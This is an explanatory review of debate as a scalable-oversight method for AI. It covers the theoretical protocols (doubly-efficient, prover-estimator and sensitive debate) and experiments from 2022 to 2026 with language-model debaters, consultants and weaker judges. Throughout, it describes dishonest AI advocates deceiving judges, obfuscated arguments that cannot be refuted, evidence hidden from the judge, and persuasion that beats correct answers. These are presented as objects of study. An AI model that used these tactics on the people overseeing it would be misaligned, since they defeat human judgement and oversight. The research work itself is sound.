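In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other. Two systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human decides which gave the most true and useful information. That system wins, the other loses, and both learn from the results. Unlike opposing lawyers, the systems may choose the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

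Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge sees this one line of argument instead of a full comparison of the two places. Two strong opponents chose that line because each thought it would win.

Irving and colleagues show how much debate could achieve in principle. A judge working alone can answer only questions he can solve himself. If one system proposes solutions, he can also answer questions whose solutions he can check. If an opponent replies, he can accept a proposal that survives the best possible reply, and each further round of replies widens the range of questions he can answer. With a polynomial number of rounds and perfect play, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, including who wins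 a game of Go with a limit on its length. A novice can't evaluate the moves, but he can watch two perfect players finish the game and count the score.

The theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy for real systems. For real systems, they rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting. They also expect debate to need roughly equal opponents, since a much stronger debater might tell lies that the other could not refute. To address this, they use the same model on both sides.

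Equally capable debaters do not always have equal chances of winning. In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues had two equally powerful search programs take turns revealing six pixels of a handwritten digit to a neural network acting as judge. The programs could not falsify the pixels they chose. The judge named the correct digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 74.4% from pixels chosen by an honest debater and a liar. The honest debater won 81.5% of the time when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. If the liar had to commit to one wrong digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time overall. Part of that last gain came from the judge having to choose between two digits instead of ten.

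Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater read the other's internal computations, which would make intentional lies easy to discover, though not necessarily to refute. But more openness between the provers does not always help the judge. *Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates* (Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz, 2018) studies debates in which one prover argues for yes, a critic looks for errors, and the judge has a tiny fixed memory. Earlier work had shown that if both provers see everything and the judge cannot toss coins, the judge can decide no more problems than he could alone. If the critic reports errors privately, the judge can decide far more. Demirci and colleagues show that he can decide still more if he can also toss coins.

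A likely reason is that hiding the criticism stops a dishonest prover from adjusting her story to meet it, but doesn't hurt an honest prover, whose account doesn't depend on it. The model makes the critic's job easier than it would be in practice, because it requires only that for each dishonest prover there is some critic who succeeds, and that critic may act as if he knew her whole account in advance.

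### A dispute over a million steps

Suppose a company has received 1,000,000 expense claims. For each one, somebody must decide whether the rules allow it and, if so, add the amount to a running total. Alice states a final total and Bob disputes it. A judge has time to examine one claim.

He asks Alice for her running total halfway through. If Bob agrees with it, the dispute must concern the second half, and if he disagrees, it must concern the first. The judge then repeats the question for the half that remains:

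| Round | Alice gives her total after claim number | Bob's response | Claims still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | Agrees | 500,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | Disagrees | 250,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | Agrees | 125,000 |
| 4 | 687,500 | Agrees | 62,500 |
| 20 | 738,202 | Disagrees | 1 |

After 20 rounds, Alice and Bob agree on the total after claim 738,201 but disagree on the total after claim 738,202. The judge reads that claim, decides whether the rules allow it and checks Alice's addition. Alice wins if her step is right and loses otherwise.

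If Alice's final total is false, she cannot successfully defend it, however much computing power she has. She starts at the correct total of zero and ends at a wrong one, so at least one of her steps must be wrong, whatever totals she claims in between. Bob can lead the judge to a wrong step if he has worked through the claims once himself. In Pesendorfer's war of information, the advocate with lower costs often won by lasting longer, but here the dispute ends after 20 rounds.

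An incompetent Bob is nearly useless. If Alice made only one mistake and Bob guesses at each step which half contains it, he has about one chance in a million of being right all 20 times, the same as if the judge picked a claim at random.

### A minimum standard for the honest side

Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned this method into a general guarantee called doubly-efficient debate. An honest prover on either side needs only polynomial time to win against an opponent with unlimited computation. The 2018 proposal, by contrast, could require an honest debater to carry out exponentially many steps, which no real system could do. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge also consults human judgement a fixed number of times, however long the computation is.

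The guarantee does not require equally capable opponents. The honest side has to meet a minimum standard, and beyond that the liar's advantage makes no difference. The standard is high, though, because an honest prover in the expenses dispute has to process all million claims correctly. The result also depends on several conditions:

- The honest prover must be able to write out the whole argument in steps that a human with enough time could check.
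- She must predict human judgement very accurately. If she is right about 99.99% of the expense claims, she is wrong about 100 of them, and a capable opponent can direct the judge to one of those.
- The human must judge the final disputed step correctly.
- If human judges might disagree, small changes in how they are likely to decide must not add up to a different answer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the last condition with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One AI system decides which studies to include and estimates that a human rater has a 75% chance of finding a serious flaw in one of them. If its opponent challenges the estimate, several raters examine that study. The first system wins if about three-quarters of them find the flaw. A small error of this kind may not matter once, but it could change the conclusion if repeated in thousands of decisions.

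The proof guarantees that honesty is a winning strategy, but not that training will produce a system that uses it. It also doesn't cover debates in which both systems are wrong.

### When nobody can find the flaw

In the expenses dispute, Bob can find Alice's mistake by doing the same work she did. This is not true of obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after debaters in earlier experiments had begun to use them. In such an argument, the honest side knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the false step with a reasonable amount of work.

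In Barnes's example, Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors, and nobody knows a feasible way to find them. Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor.

Bob has run the test, so he knows that one of Alice's ten statements is false, but he can't tell which without finding the factor. If he picks a range, Alice divides it into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. After about 300 rounds they reach a single number, which is the factor only if Bob guessed right every time.

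Making Bob exactly as capable as Alice does not help him, because she doesn't know where the factor is either and doesn't need to know. To win under these rules, Bob would have to be vastly more powerful than she is. If the rules let him argue his own case, he could show the judge the test in this example. This would not work if he knew the answer for reasons he could not explain to the judge.

Doubly-efficient debate prevents this trick by making Alice write out her argument in full, which she can't do for so many possible factors. This also excludes true arguments that are too long to write out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) compares the requirement to making a programmer document every part of a large program in advance, when a reviewer might have questioned only one function.

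### Betting on the parts of an argument

The 2025 paper changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, now gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one of these claims and says whether his figure is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one simple enough for a human to judge. Alice gains points if Bob's figure was wrong in the direction she named, and loses points if it was wrong in the other.

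In the prime-number example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it. He therefore gives each of Alice's ten statements a 90% chance of being true. If the judge could check one range immediately, Alice could pick a range at random and say that 90% is too low. She would gain 0.1 point nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, so her average gain would be zero. Bob has also said that her main claim is false, so she gets no credit for that either.

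This puts the burden of proof on Alice. If neither can find a flaw, she loses, whereas Bob lost under the earlier rules. A burden of proof similarly protected the judge from a weak defence in the economic example of hidden proof.

Bob needs more computing power than Alice, though the theorem limits how much more. If Alice makes *q* smaller claims at a time, the limit includes a factor of 2 to the power 3*q*, which is 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten. His effort is therefore comparable to hers only if she makes very few claims at a time. When Alice is honest, she can win however much computing power Bob has.

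She can do so only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts change the conclusion only slightly. A correct mathematical proof with 100 necessary steps is not stable. Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and that he does not know which. He then gives each step a 99% chance of being right but the whole proof no chance, and Alice can show only that he is off by one percentage point on whichever step she chooses. An obfuscated argument could look exactly the same, so the rules have to reject both.

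Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this failure safe, because an unstable argument can make the judge reject a true claim but does not help a dishonest prover. They suggest debaters could use machine-checked proofs for mathematics and reserve estimates for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. That division would work well for a medical review, but less well for a criminal case that depends on one disputed identification.

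The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may be wrong about a particular one. The theorem shows only that a suitable Bob exists for each Alice. The proof constructs him using the true answers, so in practice training would have to find him some other way. The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which a July 2026 revision corrected.

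### Checking at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaced Bob's estimates with a simpler task. Bob first calculates how sensitive Alice's conclusion is to errors in her smaller claims. If it is too sensitive, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks one of her claims at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that claim.

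Suppose Alice argues that most of 99 published papers support some conclusion by claiming that 66 of them do. If most of the papers don't support it, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Checking one of the 66 at random has at least a one in four chance of exposing her, and sixteen independent debates will do so about 99% of the time. If she had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single false claim could change the majority and a random check might have only a 2% chance of finding it, so Bob can reject that argument as too sensitive.

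The method needs more debates when claims divide into smaller claims several times. With a one-quarter chance of success at each of three levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false argument. About 300 debates are enough to expose it with 99% confidence. That is still far fewer than the 970,299 claims at the bottom level if every claim divides into 99.

Li and colleagues' result holds for each individual question. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make honesty easier to train for. Bob needs to understand how the argument fits together, but he does not have to know which of Alice's claims are true. He can therefore be much less capable than Alice, even when she is lying.

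This does not remove the limit on the kinds of argument that debate can handle. An honest Alice whose only evidence is 50 papers out of 99 still loses. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this general kind can do substantially better while treating human judgement as a black box, even if Bob is honest and helps the judge as much as he can. They count Bob's uses of the black box as well as the judge's. More computing power would not overcome that limit, because Bob would still lack access to more human judgements.

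### Does debate assume equals?

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two systems with equal abilities, at least one of which is truthful. They argue that neither assumption may be realistic. Whether debate assumes equal abilities depends on the protocol:

| Protocol | Honest side | How powerful the dishonest side may be | What the honest side must do |
|---|---|---|---|
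| 2018 debate | Either | About equal | Find the best arguments and replies |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Either | Unlimited | Work through the full argument |
| Prover-estimator debate | Prover | Unlimited | Give a stable argument and know all its parts |
| Prover-estimator debate | Estimator | Somewhat less powerful than the estimator | Give probabilities the prover cannot improve on |
| Sensitive debate | Prover | Unlimited | Give a stable argument and know all its parts |
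| Sensitive debate | Critic | Unlimited | Measure sensitivity and choose claims at random |

So the objection about equal abilities applies to the original proposal and partly to prover-estimator debate, but not to the other protocols. The objection about truthfulness is stronger. Competition rewards each system for exposing the other's lies, but Irving and colleagues describe how this check could fail during training. Two systems that have become honest might lose the ability to refute lies, and then one could start lying and win for a while. Two copies of the same model might also share blind spots, in which case equal ability would not help expose an error that both make.

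### Using one prover

Chen and colleagues return to a single prover, but let its computation consult human judgement or a large database. Their main method requires the computation to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if a small share of the consulted answers is wrong. The judge can then rely on random checks.

Suppose the question is only whether the million expense claims total more than £40 million, and the answer would stay the same even if any 1% of the decisions were wrong. The prover can then give a false answer only if she gets more than 10,000 decisions wrong. If the judge checks 500 decisions at random, he has more than a 99% chance of finding at least one of those errors.

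The judge also needs to know that the prover added everything correctly. Addition requires no human judgement, so an older interactive proof can verify it. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover must first send a short numerical summary of all the answers so that she can't change them once she learns which ones the judge will check.

Another of their methods works without robustness if the source of answers is a low-degree polynomial, a simple algebraic form. One can convert a database into that form, but there is no obvious way to convert human judgement. This method and some of the others are secure only against provers limited to polynomial time, so the judge has to assume that a dishonest prover's computing power is limited.

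Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method can work for every computation that consults a black box. If the result depends on each of many unpredictable answers from the box, the judge has to check them all.

That is the situation when the company wants its exact total. One wrong decision among a million would make the total false, and 500 random checks would have only a 0.05% chance of catching it. A second prover who has checked every claim can show the judge the error. An opponent therefore helps most when the answer depends on a single fact that someone else can find, and is least necessary when so many facts support the answer that random checks would expose a lie.

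## Matched AI debaters before a weaker judge, 2022 to 2026

The theorems about competing provers show what a well-played contest can achieve, but not how well language models argue in ordinary prose or whether a judge who knows less than the debaters can follow the argument. Since 2022, researchers have tested this by running debates on questions with known answers and counting how often the judge chooses correctly.

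### The standard experiment

Each question usually has two answers, one right and one wrong, and each debater has to defend one. The debaters are typically two copies of the same model with the same information, so the only advantage either has is defending the right answer.

Researchers make the judge weaker in one of two ways. Some withhold information from the judge. They use hard questions about science-fiction stories from the QuALITY dataset and let only the debaters read the story. The debaters can quote short passages, and software confirms that each quotation appears in the text. A debater can therefore omit a damaging passage but can't invent a helpful one, so the quotations are what economists call hard evidence. Others show the judge everything but use a less capable model as the judge.

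An experiment with matched debaters can show how much an opponent helps the judge, but not whether the opponent needs to be equally capable. Measuring that help also requires a one-sided hearing for comparison, and Michael and colleagues designed consultancy for this purpose. The judge questions a single consultant, who is equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and the judge doesn't know which. The consultant may write twice as much per round as a debater, so that the judge can read as much argument in either format.

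Consultancy is in effect an ex parte hearing in which the advocate has no duty of candour. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that something similar happens whenever a person has to decide whether to accept a chatbot's answer.

### How the comparison may flatter debate

Michael and colleagues made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time for two reasons. First, this imitates the worst case of a common training method in which people rate an AI model's answers. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, training rewards answers that merely sound true. Second, the even split makes the two answers equally likely at the start, as in a debate, so a judge can't score well just by trusting the consultant.

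But many real advisers are right more than half the time, and that could change the result. In the 2023 experiment, people acting as dishonest consultants deceived the judge in 40% of cases, so judges were right in the other 60%. Accuracy over all the human consultancies was 74%, which implies about 88% when the consultant was honest. If consultants had argued for the right answer with probability *h*, and judges had behaved in the same way, then:

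accuracy = 0.88*h* + 0.60(1 − *h*)

This gives 74% with *h* at 0.5 and 85% with *h* at 0.9, the latter slightly better than the 84% that judges achieved in human debates. The calculation is rough because judges would trust a consultant more if they knew he was usually right, and a consultant who picks his own answer will tend to be wrong on the hardest questions, where the judge is least likely to notice.

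Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also think that the even split makes consultancy too easy to beat, so they tested open consultancy as well, in which the consultant argues for the answer it believes. An earlier experiment suggests that such an adviser can be useful without an opponent. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who answered questions with the help of an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without it.

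### Debates about a hidden story

In the first experiments, Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) tested one-turn and two-turn debates on QuALITY questions, with people as both debaters and judges. According to Kenton and colleagues, the debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues got better results in 2023 with longer debates and more practised debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. They also used GPT-4 as a debater and consultant. The judges were people in every case:

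| | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The score is the logarithmic one described at the beginning, on which a judge who said 50% and stopped at once would get −1. Judges did better than that only in the human debates. In the other three conditions, they were usually right, but they lost more points through confident mistakes and extra rounds than they gained.

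GPT-4's debates were as evenly matched as the human ones, but adding a second GPT-4 to argue the other side did not help the judge. Like Agmon's two poor litigants, the debaters were equal but not good enough. GPT-4 was poor at finding evidence. Its debaters quoted about 127 characters of new text per round, compared with 362 for human debaters, and often repeated passages they had already used. GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges. They were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one, so an opponent had little deception to expose.

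Michael and colleagues then went through the human debates in which the judge chose wrongly, of which there were about 24. Several faults could apply to the same debate:

| Fault | Share of wrongly decided debates |
|---|---|
| The honest side left out important evidence | 46% |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% |
| The honest side did not respond to the other side's arguments | 21% |
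| The honest side said something false, and the opponent exposed it | 8% |

In at least one debate, the person defending the right answer lied on purpose because he or she thought it would help.

The 46% is 11 debates out of 154. If better use of the evidence had corrected all 11, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 92%, close to the highest score the researchers thought possible given that some questions were ambiguous. The real gain would probably be smaller, since judges contributed to some of the same errors and more skilful debaters would also be better at defending wrong answers. But in a large share of the failures, the honest advocate had access to the decisive passage and did not use it, a problem that a better opponent can't fix.

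In consultancy, unlike in debate, the most common fault was that the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was hiding it. This happened in 52% of the wrong decisions. A more skilful consultant would presumably hide evidence better, so greater skill should lower accuracy in consultancy but raise it in debate.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested that prediction with a range of models as debaters and consultants. They made some models more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most likely to convince. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. With consultants, judges became less accurate as persuasiveness increased.

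Their best debaters gave much stronger results than GPT-4 had the year before:

| Judge | Without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael (2024) trained models to win debates against copies of themselves, and this training also made judges more accurate.

Debate also helped people know when they were right. When Khan and colleagues discarded every judgement in which a person was less than 75% confident, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. In practice, someone could use such a rule to decide which cases to refer to a better-informed judge.

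These results depend on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story, and a judge who had never read the original could not tell. The judge would be in the position that Krishna and Morgan described, listening to two extreme experts with no evidence. When the judge is able to read the text, providing it works better than debate. An AI judge with the whole story was right 92.5% of the time.

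### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science questions for which the debaters had no text hidden from the judge. Two copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated before four judges, one of which was Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

Debate beat ordinary consultancy on every type of task. It did much less well against a judge who simply answered the question alone. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the results were:

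- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, was less accurate after a debate than without one.
- GPT-3.5 was more accurate after a debate.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, as capable as the debaters, was less accurate after a debate.

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most informative, and conclude that debate helped them slightly or not at all. The large gains in the story experiments therefore came mostly from giving judges facts they could not otherwise get, and much less from giving them a second opinion about facts they already had.

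In open consultancy, a consultant chose which answer to defend and had no opponent. On the text questions with nothing hidden, it chose correctly 84% of the time, but the judge was about equally likely to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, the judge accepted fewer right answers but rejected many more wrong ones. Overall accuracy can hide this benefit because most of the chosen answers were right.

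As an invented example, suppose that 84 of 100 answers are right and a judge who hears only the consultant accepts 90% of both right and wrong answers. He accepts about 76 right answers and rejects about 2 wrong ones, so his accuracy is 77%. With an opponent present, he accepts 80% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones. He then accepts about 67 right answers and rejects about 9 wrong ones, so his accuracy is 76%. The opponent barely changes the judge's accuracy but helps him catch about seven more errors. That tradeoff is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer is especially harmful, as it is when the judge's decisions train the model. If the judge only wants the best chance of a right answer to an ordinary question, he may do as well with the consultant alone.

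### A critic who may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) used a fairer comparison, in which no model had to defend an answer it disagreed with. One copy of a model, the proposer, solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution. A second copy, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model, the judge, saw the problem and solution and decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge received the proposer's argument but not the critic's.

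They measured judges by a score called macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%. The critic made a large difference in three of the five pairings of models and none in the other two:

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems solved alone: debater, judge | Gain from having a critic | Judge checked the work: without critic, with critic |
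|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | 7 to 14 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | 14 points | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | 16 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | No clear gain | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | No clear gain | 67%, 53% |

The range in the first row comes from two sets of instructions to the judge. The last column comes from a review of transcripts in which the judge decided correctly.

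Elasky and colleagues found that these results are better explained by how well the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones. It was better at this than the judge in the three successful pairings and about as good as the judge in the other two. The gap between advocates and judge in how many problems each can solve does not explain the results, because it was about nine percentage points both in the first pairing, where the critic helped, and in the gpt-oss pairing, where it did not.

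The judges also differed across pairings in how they used the critic. On a programming problem, a critic might claim that the program gives the wrong output for a particular input, and the judge can work through that input to see whether the critic is right. Judges in the successful pairings did this kind of checking. In the other two pairings, judges checked less once they had heard a critic, and tended to treat its disagreement as one more opinion to report.

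Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis, since five pairings can't establish a general rule. Both conditions also held in the same three pairings and failed in the other two, so these results don't show whether a good critic would help a judge who doesn't check, or whether checking helps when the critic is no better than the judge.

Most of the benefit came from catching errors the judge would otherwise have missed. In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. The critic's opening statement produced the whole gain, and a further round of argument changed almost nothing. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second independent consultant did not match this gain, so extra computing power alone does not explain it.

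I am less sure what the judge contributed, because in the successful pairings, judges who heard the critic scored within three points of the critic's own score. A user could have had nearly the same accuracy by accepting the critic's verdict. The judge would matter more if the critic had a reason to lie, because the judge could reject objections that failed when checked. But these critics were free to agree with the proposer, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well a judge resists a dishonest critic.

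### People and models as judges

In most of these experiments, the judges began with no strong opinion. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recorded what judges believed before hearing any argument. The 100 questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides, with no hidden text.

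Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, a statistically significant improvement. Among people who questioned a single consultant, it fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. Only half the consultants argued for the right answer, so this was again the harsher form of consultancy.

The comparison between the two groups is weaker evidence than the improvement within the debate group. The percentages are consistent with 92 people in the debate group, of whom 38 were correct at first and 53 at the end, and 80 in the consultancy group, of whom 41 were correct at first and 39 at the end. The final scores differ by about nine percentage points, which chance could easily produce in groups of that size. The debate group also started ten points lower, well below what guessing would give, so part of its rise may be recovery from an unlucky start. The study is good evidence that debate can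 correct people's mistakes even when they already have an opinion, but it is less clear how much better debate is than hearing one side.

Combining people's answers helped more than having them talk. When Carro and colleagues counted groups' votes after a debate and gave more weight to confident voters, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Groups that read the debate and then discussed the question for a few minutes did no better than before the discussion. Real juries deliberate for much longer, but this result doesn't support the idea that jurors' discussion makes up for what the advocates missed.

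The results for AI judges were mixed. Without any instructions about what to believe, they scored as follows:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Of these changes, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most of these judges already knew the answers to most of the questions, so a debate could help them on few questions and could only confuse them on the rest.

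Carro and colleagues also told some AI judges to start with a true or false belief about the subject. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then gained significantly from debate, by about seven and ten points. The paper's title is therefore too strong. Some of the weaker models corrected their judgements, but not reliably.

Claude Sonnet 4 is an exception to the claim that opposed advocates counteract a judge's bias. When Carro and colleagues gave it a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% after a debate, but when they gave it a false one, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%. It seems to have found support in the debate for whatever it already believed. Thibaut's group had found the opposite with people in 1972. Claude may also have followed its instructions too closely, since they told it to keep its assigned view unless the debate gave it a good reason to change.

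### What the second side adds

A simple example explains much of this pattern. Suppose a strong model proposes 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong. Working alone, the judge spots 20 of the wrong ones, so an opponent can help only with the other 20. The opponent finds the flaw in 12 of these, and the judge can confirm 10 after seeing the objections. The judge now makes 10 fewer mistakes, but if bad objections also lead the judge to reject 3 right answers, the net gain is 7 correct judgments.

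A second debater helps a great deal when the judge cannot see the story. The judge can spot very few errors alone, but the opponent can look up the relevant passage, and the judge then only has to read a verified quotation to confirm the error.

The gain may disappear for several reasons when the judge can see everything. Most of the AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment made few mistakes to begin with. Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, probably overlooked many of the same errors as the debaters. Gemma 7B may have been too weak to confirm a sound objection. An opponent therefore probably helps most when the judge is weak enough to miss errors but strong enough to recognise them when somebody points them out. Carro and colleagues suggest something similar, but note that their human judges, who were probably furthest below the debaters in ability, still benefited.

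On this account, the opponent needs to find flaws that the judge misses, but does not have to be as good as the proposer. These experiments can't test whether a weaker opponent is enough, because the proposer and opponent were nearly always the same model.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, show what can happen when the judge is very weak. They took 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two different models had given different answers, one of them right. The judges were small models that could answer only 19.6% of the questions alone. Averaged over all the conditions, their accuracy was:

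| What the judge received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two models debating each other | 49.2% |
| Two models giving separate advice | 57.0% |
| Two models trying to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |

On average, the debates did not help these judges do better than picking between the two models' answers at random, which would have been right half the time. The judges did better when the same models advised them separately, perhaps because they had trouble following the arguments in a debate. With more capable judges, debate did about three points better than the cooperative method.

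The models were unevenly matched. In each pair, one had the right answer to about 65% of these questions and the other to about 35%. A judge who always accepted the stronger model's answer would have been right 64.6% of the time, more often than with any of the three methods. But the judge would have needed to know which model was stronger.

The cooperative method helps a weak judge by leaving it less to do. The two models nearly always ended up agreeing, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted their joint answer in 605 of 607 cases. It would have had almost no protection against a false answer that both models agreed on. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honestly trying to find the right answer.

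## Unequal AI debaters, 2024 to 2026

Most AI debate experiments set two copies of one model against each other, so they can't show how much weaker one debater can be before the judge becomes less accurate. Some build this equality into their measurements. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025), for example, defines a judge's accuracy as how often it picks the right answer after a debate between "two identical copies of a debater".

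The evidence about unequal debaters therefore comes mostly from studies with another purpose, such as ranking models or training them.

### Tournaments between unequal debaters

Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 AI debaters, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. The underlying model was the best predictor of how persuasive a debater was. Defending the right answer also helped, and it helped persuasive debaters more than unpersuasive ones. This is encouraging if the honest debater is stronger than its opponent but worrying if it is weaker, because weak debaters gain the least from being right.

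Carro and colleagues found a hint that the truth may have no built-in advantage. When several copies of one AI judge discussed a debate, a minority with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one. In panels of different models, minorities with the wrong answer switched more often.

*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) reports another tournament, in which four models of different strength debated before seven judges. With GPT-4o judging, the strongest debater, Mistral Large, won 215 of 600 debates and the weakest, Mistral 7B, won 68. If each model took part in half the debates, those are win rates of 72% and 23%. Six of the seven judges ranked the debaters in the same order, but the weakest judge, also Mistral 7B, could not distinguish between them.

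The paper presents this as evidence that weak judges can evaluate stronger models. The judges can apparently tell which debater argues better, but that is different from telling which answer is correct. A judge who always chose the better debater, whichever answer it defended, would rank the debaters perfectly and get half the questions wrong.

Win rates do put a limit on accuracy. Suppose a strong and a weak debater argue every question twice, swapping answers in between. A judge who is always right gives each of them one win per question, so the strong debater can win more than half the debates only through wrong verdicts:

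judge's error rate ≥ strong debater's win rate − 1/2

Reedi and colleagues swapped answers in this way. They gave a single model 35 sets of instructions to argue by reason, authority, emotional appeal and so on. The model debated itself under different instructions, about stories the judge could not read. After each round of competition, the researchers replaced the worse half of the instruction sets with variations on the better half. For comparison, they did the opposite in one group and kept the worst.

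By the sixteenth round, the instructions to argue by reason had an average rating above 750, while the deliberately inept group stayed below 300. The ratings follow the Elo system used in chess, in which a lead of 450 points means winning about 93% of the time. At that win rate, the judge must get at least 43% of the debates between the two groups wrong. When the inept side has the right answer, the judge can choose it at most 14% of the time.

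These are predictions from the ratings, not counts of verdicts, and few real advocates argue badly on purpose. But both sides were the same model with the same access to the story, and a difference in how they argued was enough to make the debate nearly useless to the judge. When both debaters had the same instructions, better instructions still improved the judge's accuracy. In one run with ten questions, a debater's rating and the judge's accuracy correlated at 0.89.

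### Strengthening one side at a time

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, by Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), comes closest to a direct test. One model, the proposer, writes a program, and a critic may then object to it before a weaker judge decides. The researchers could strengthen either debater independently by letting it produce up to 20 attempts and keeping the best. The debaters were Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini.

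With no critic, a stronger proposer won the judge's approval more often while its programs became less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect, even when only the proposer got extra attempts. Letting the proposer reply raised accuracy further. Strengthening the critic as well brought small gains that were not statistically significant.

So an ordinary critic was enough to restrain a stronger proposer. This fits the evidence from Manhattan's Housing Court, where supervised beginners made a large difference. However, the published chart covers ten programming questions, and giving one model 20 attempts may create a much smaller gap than the one between a strong model and a weak one. A larger gap could cause trouble. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models produce work that is harder to criticise, although they also become better critics.

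The kind of advantage one debater has probably matters too. Arnesen, Rein and Michael report in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. When the judge instead read one speech for each answer, written by models that could not see each other's arguments, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% after a debate. Almost all the benefit therefore came from hearing both cases rather than from rebuttal. For debaters like these, being worse at finding evidence should do more harm than being worse at answering an opponent.

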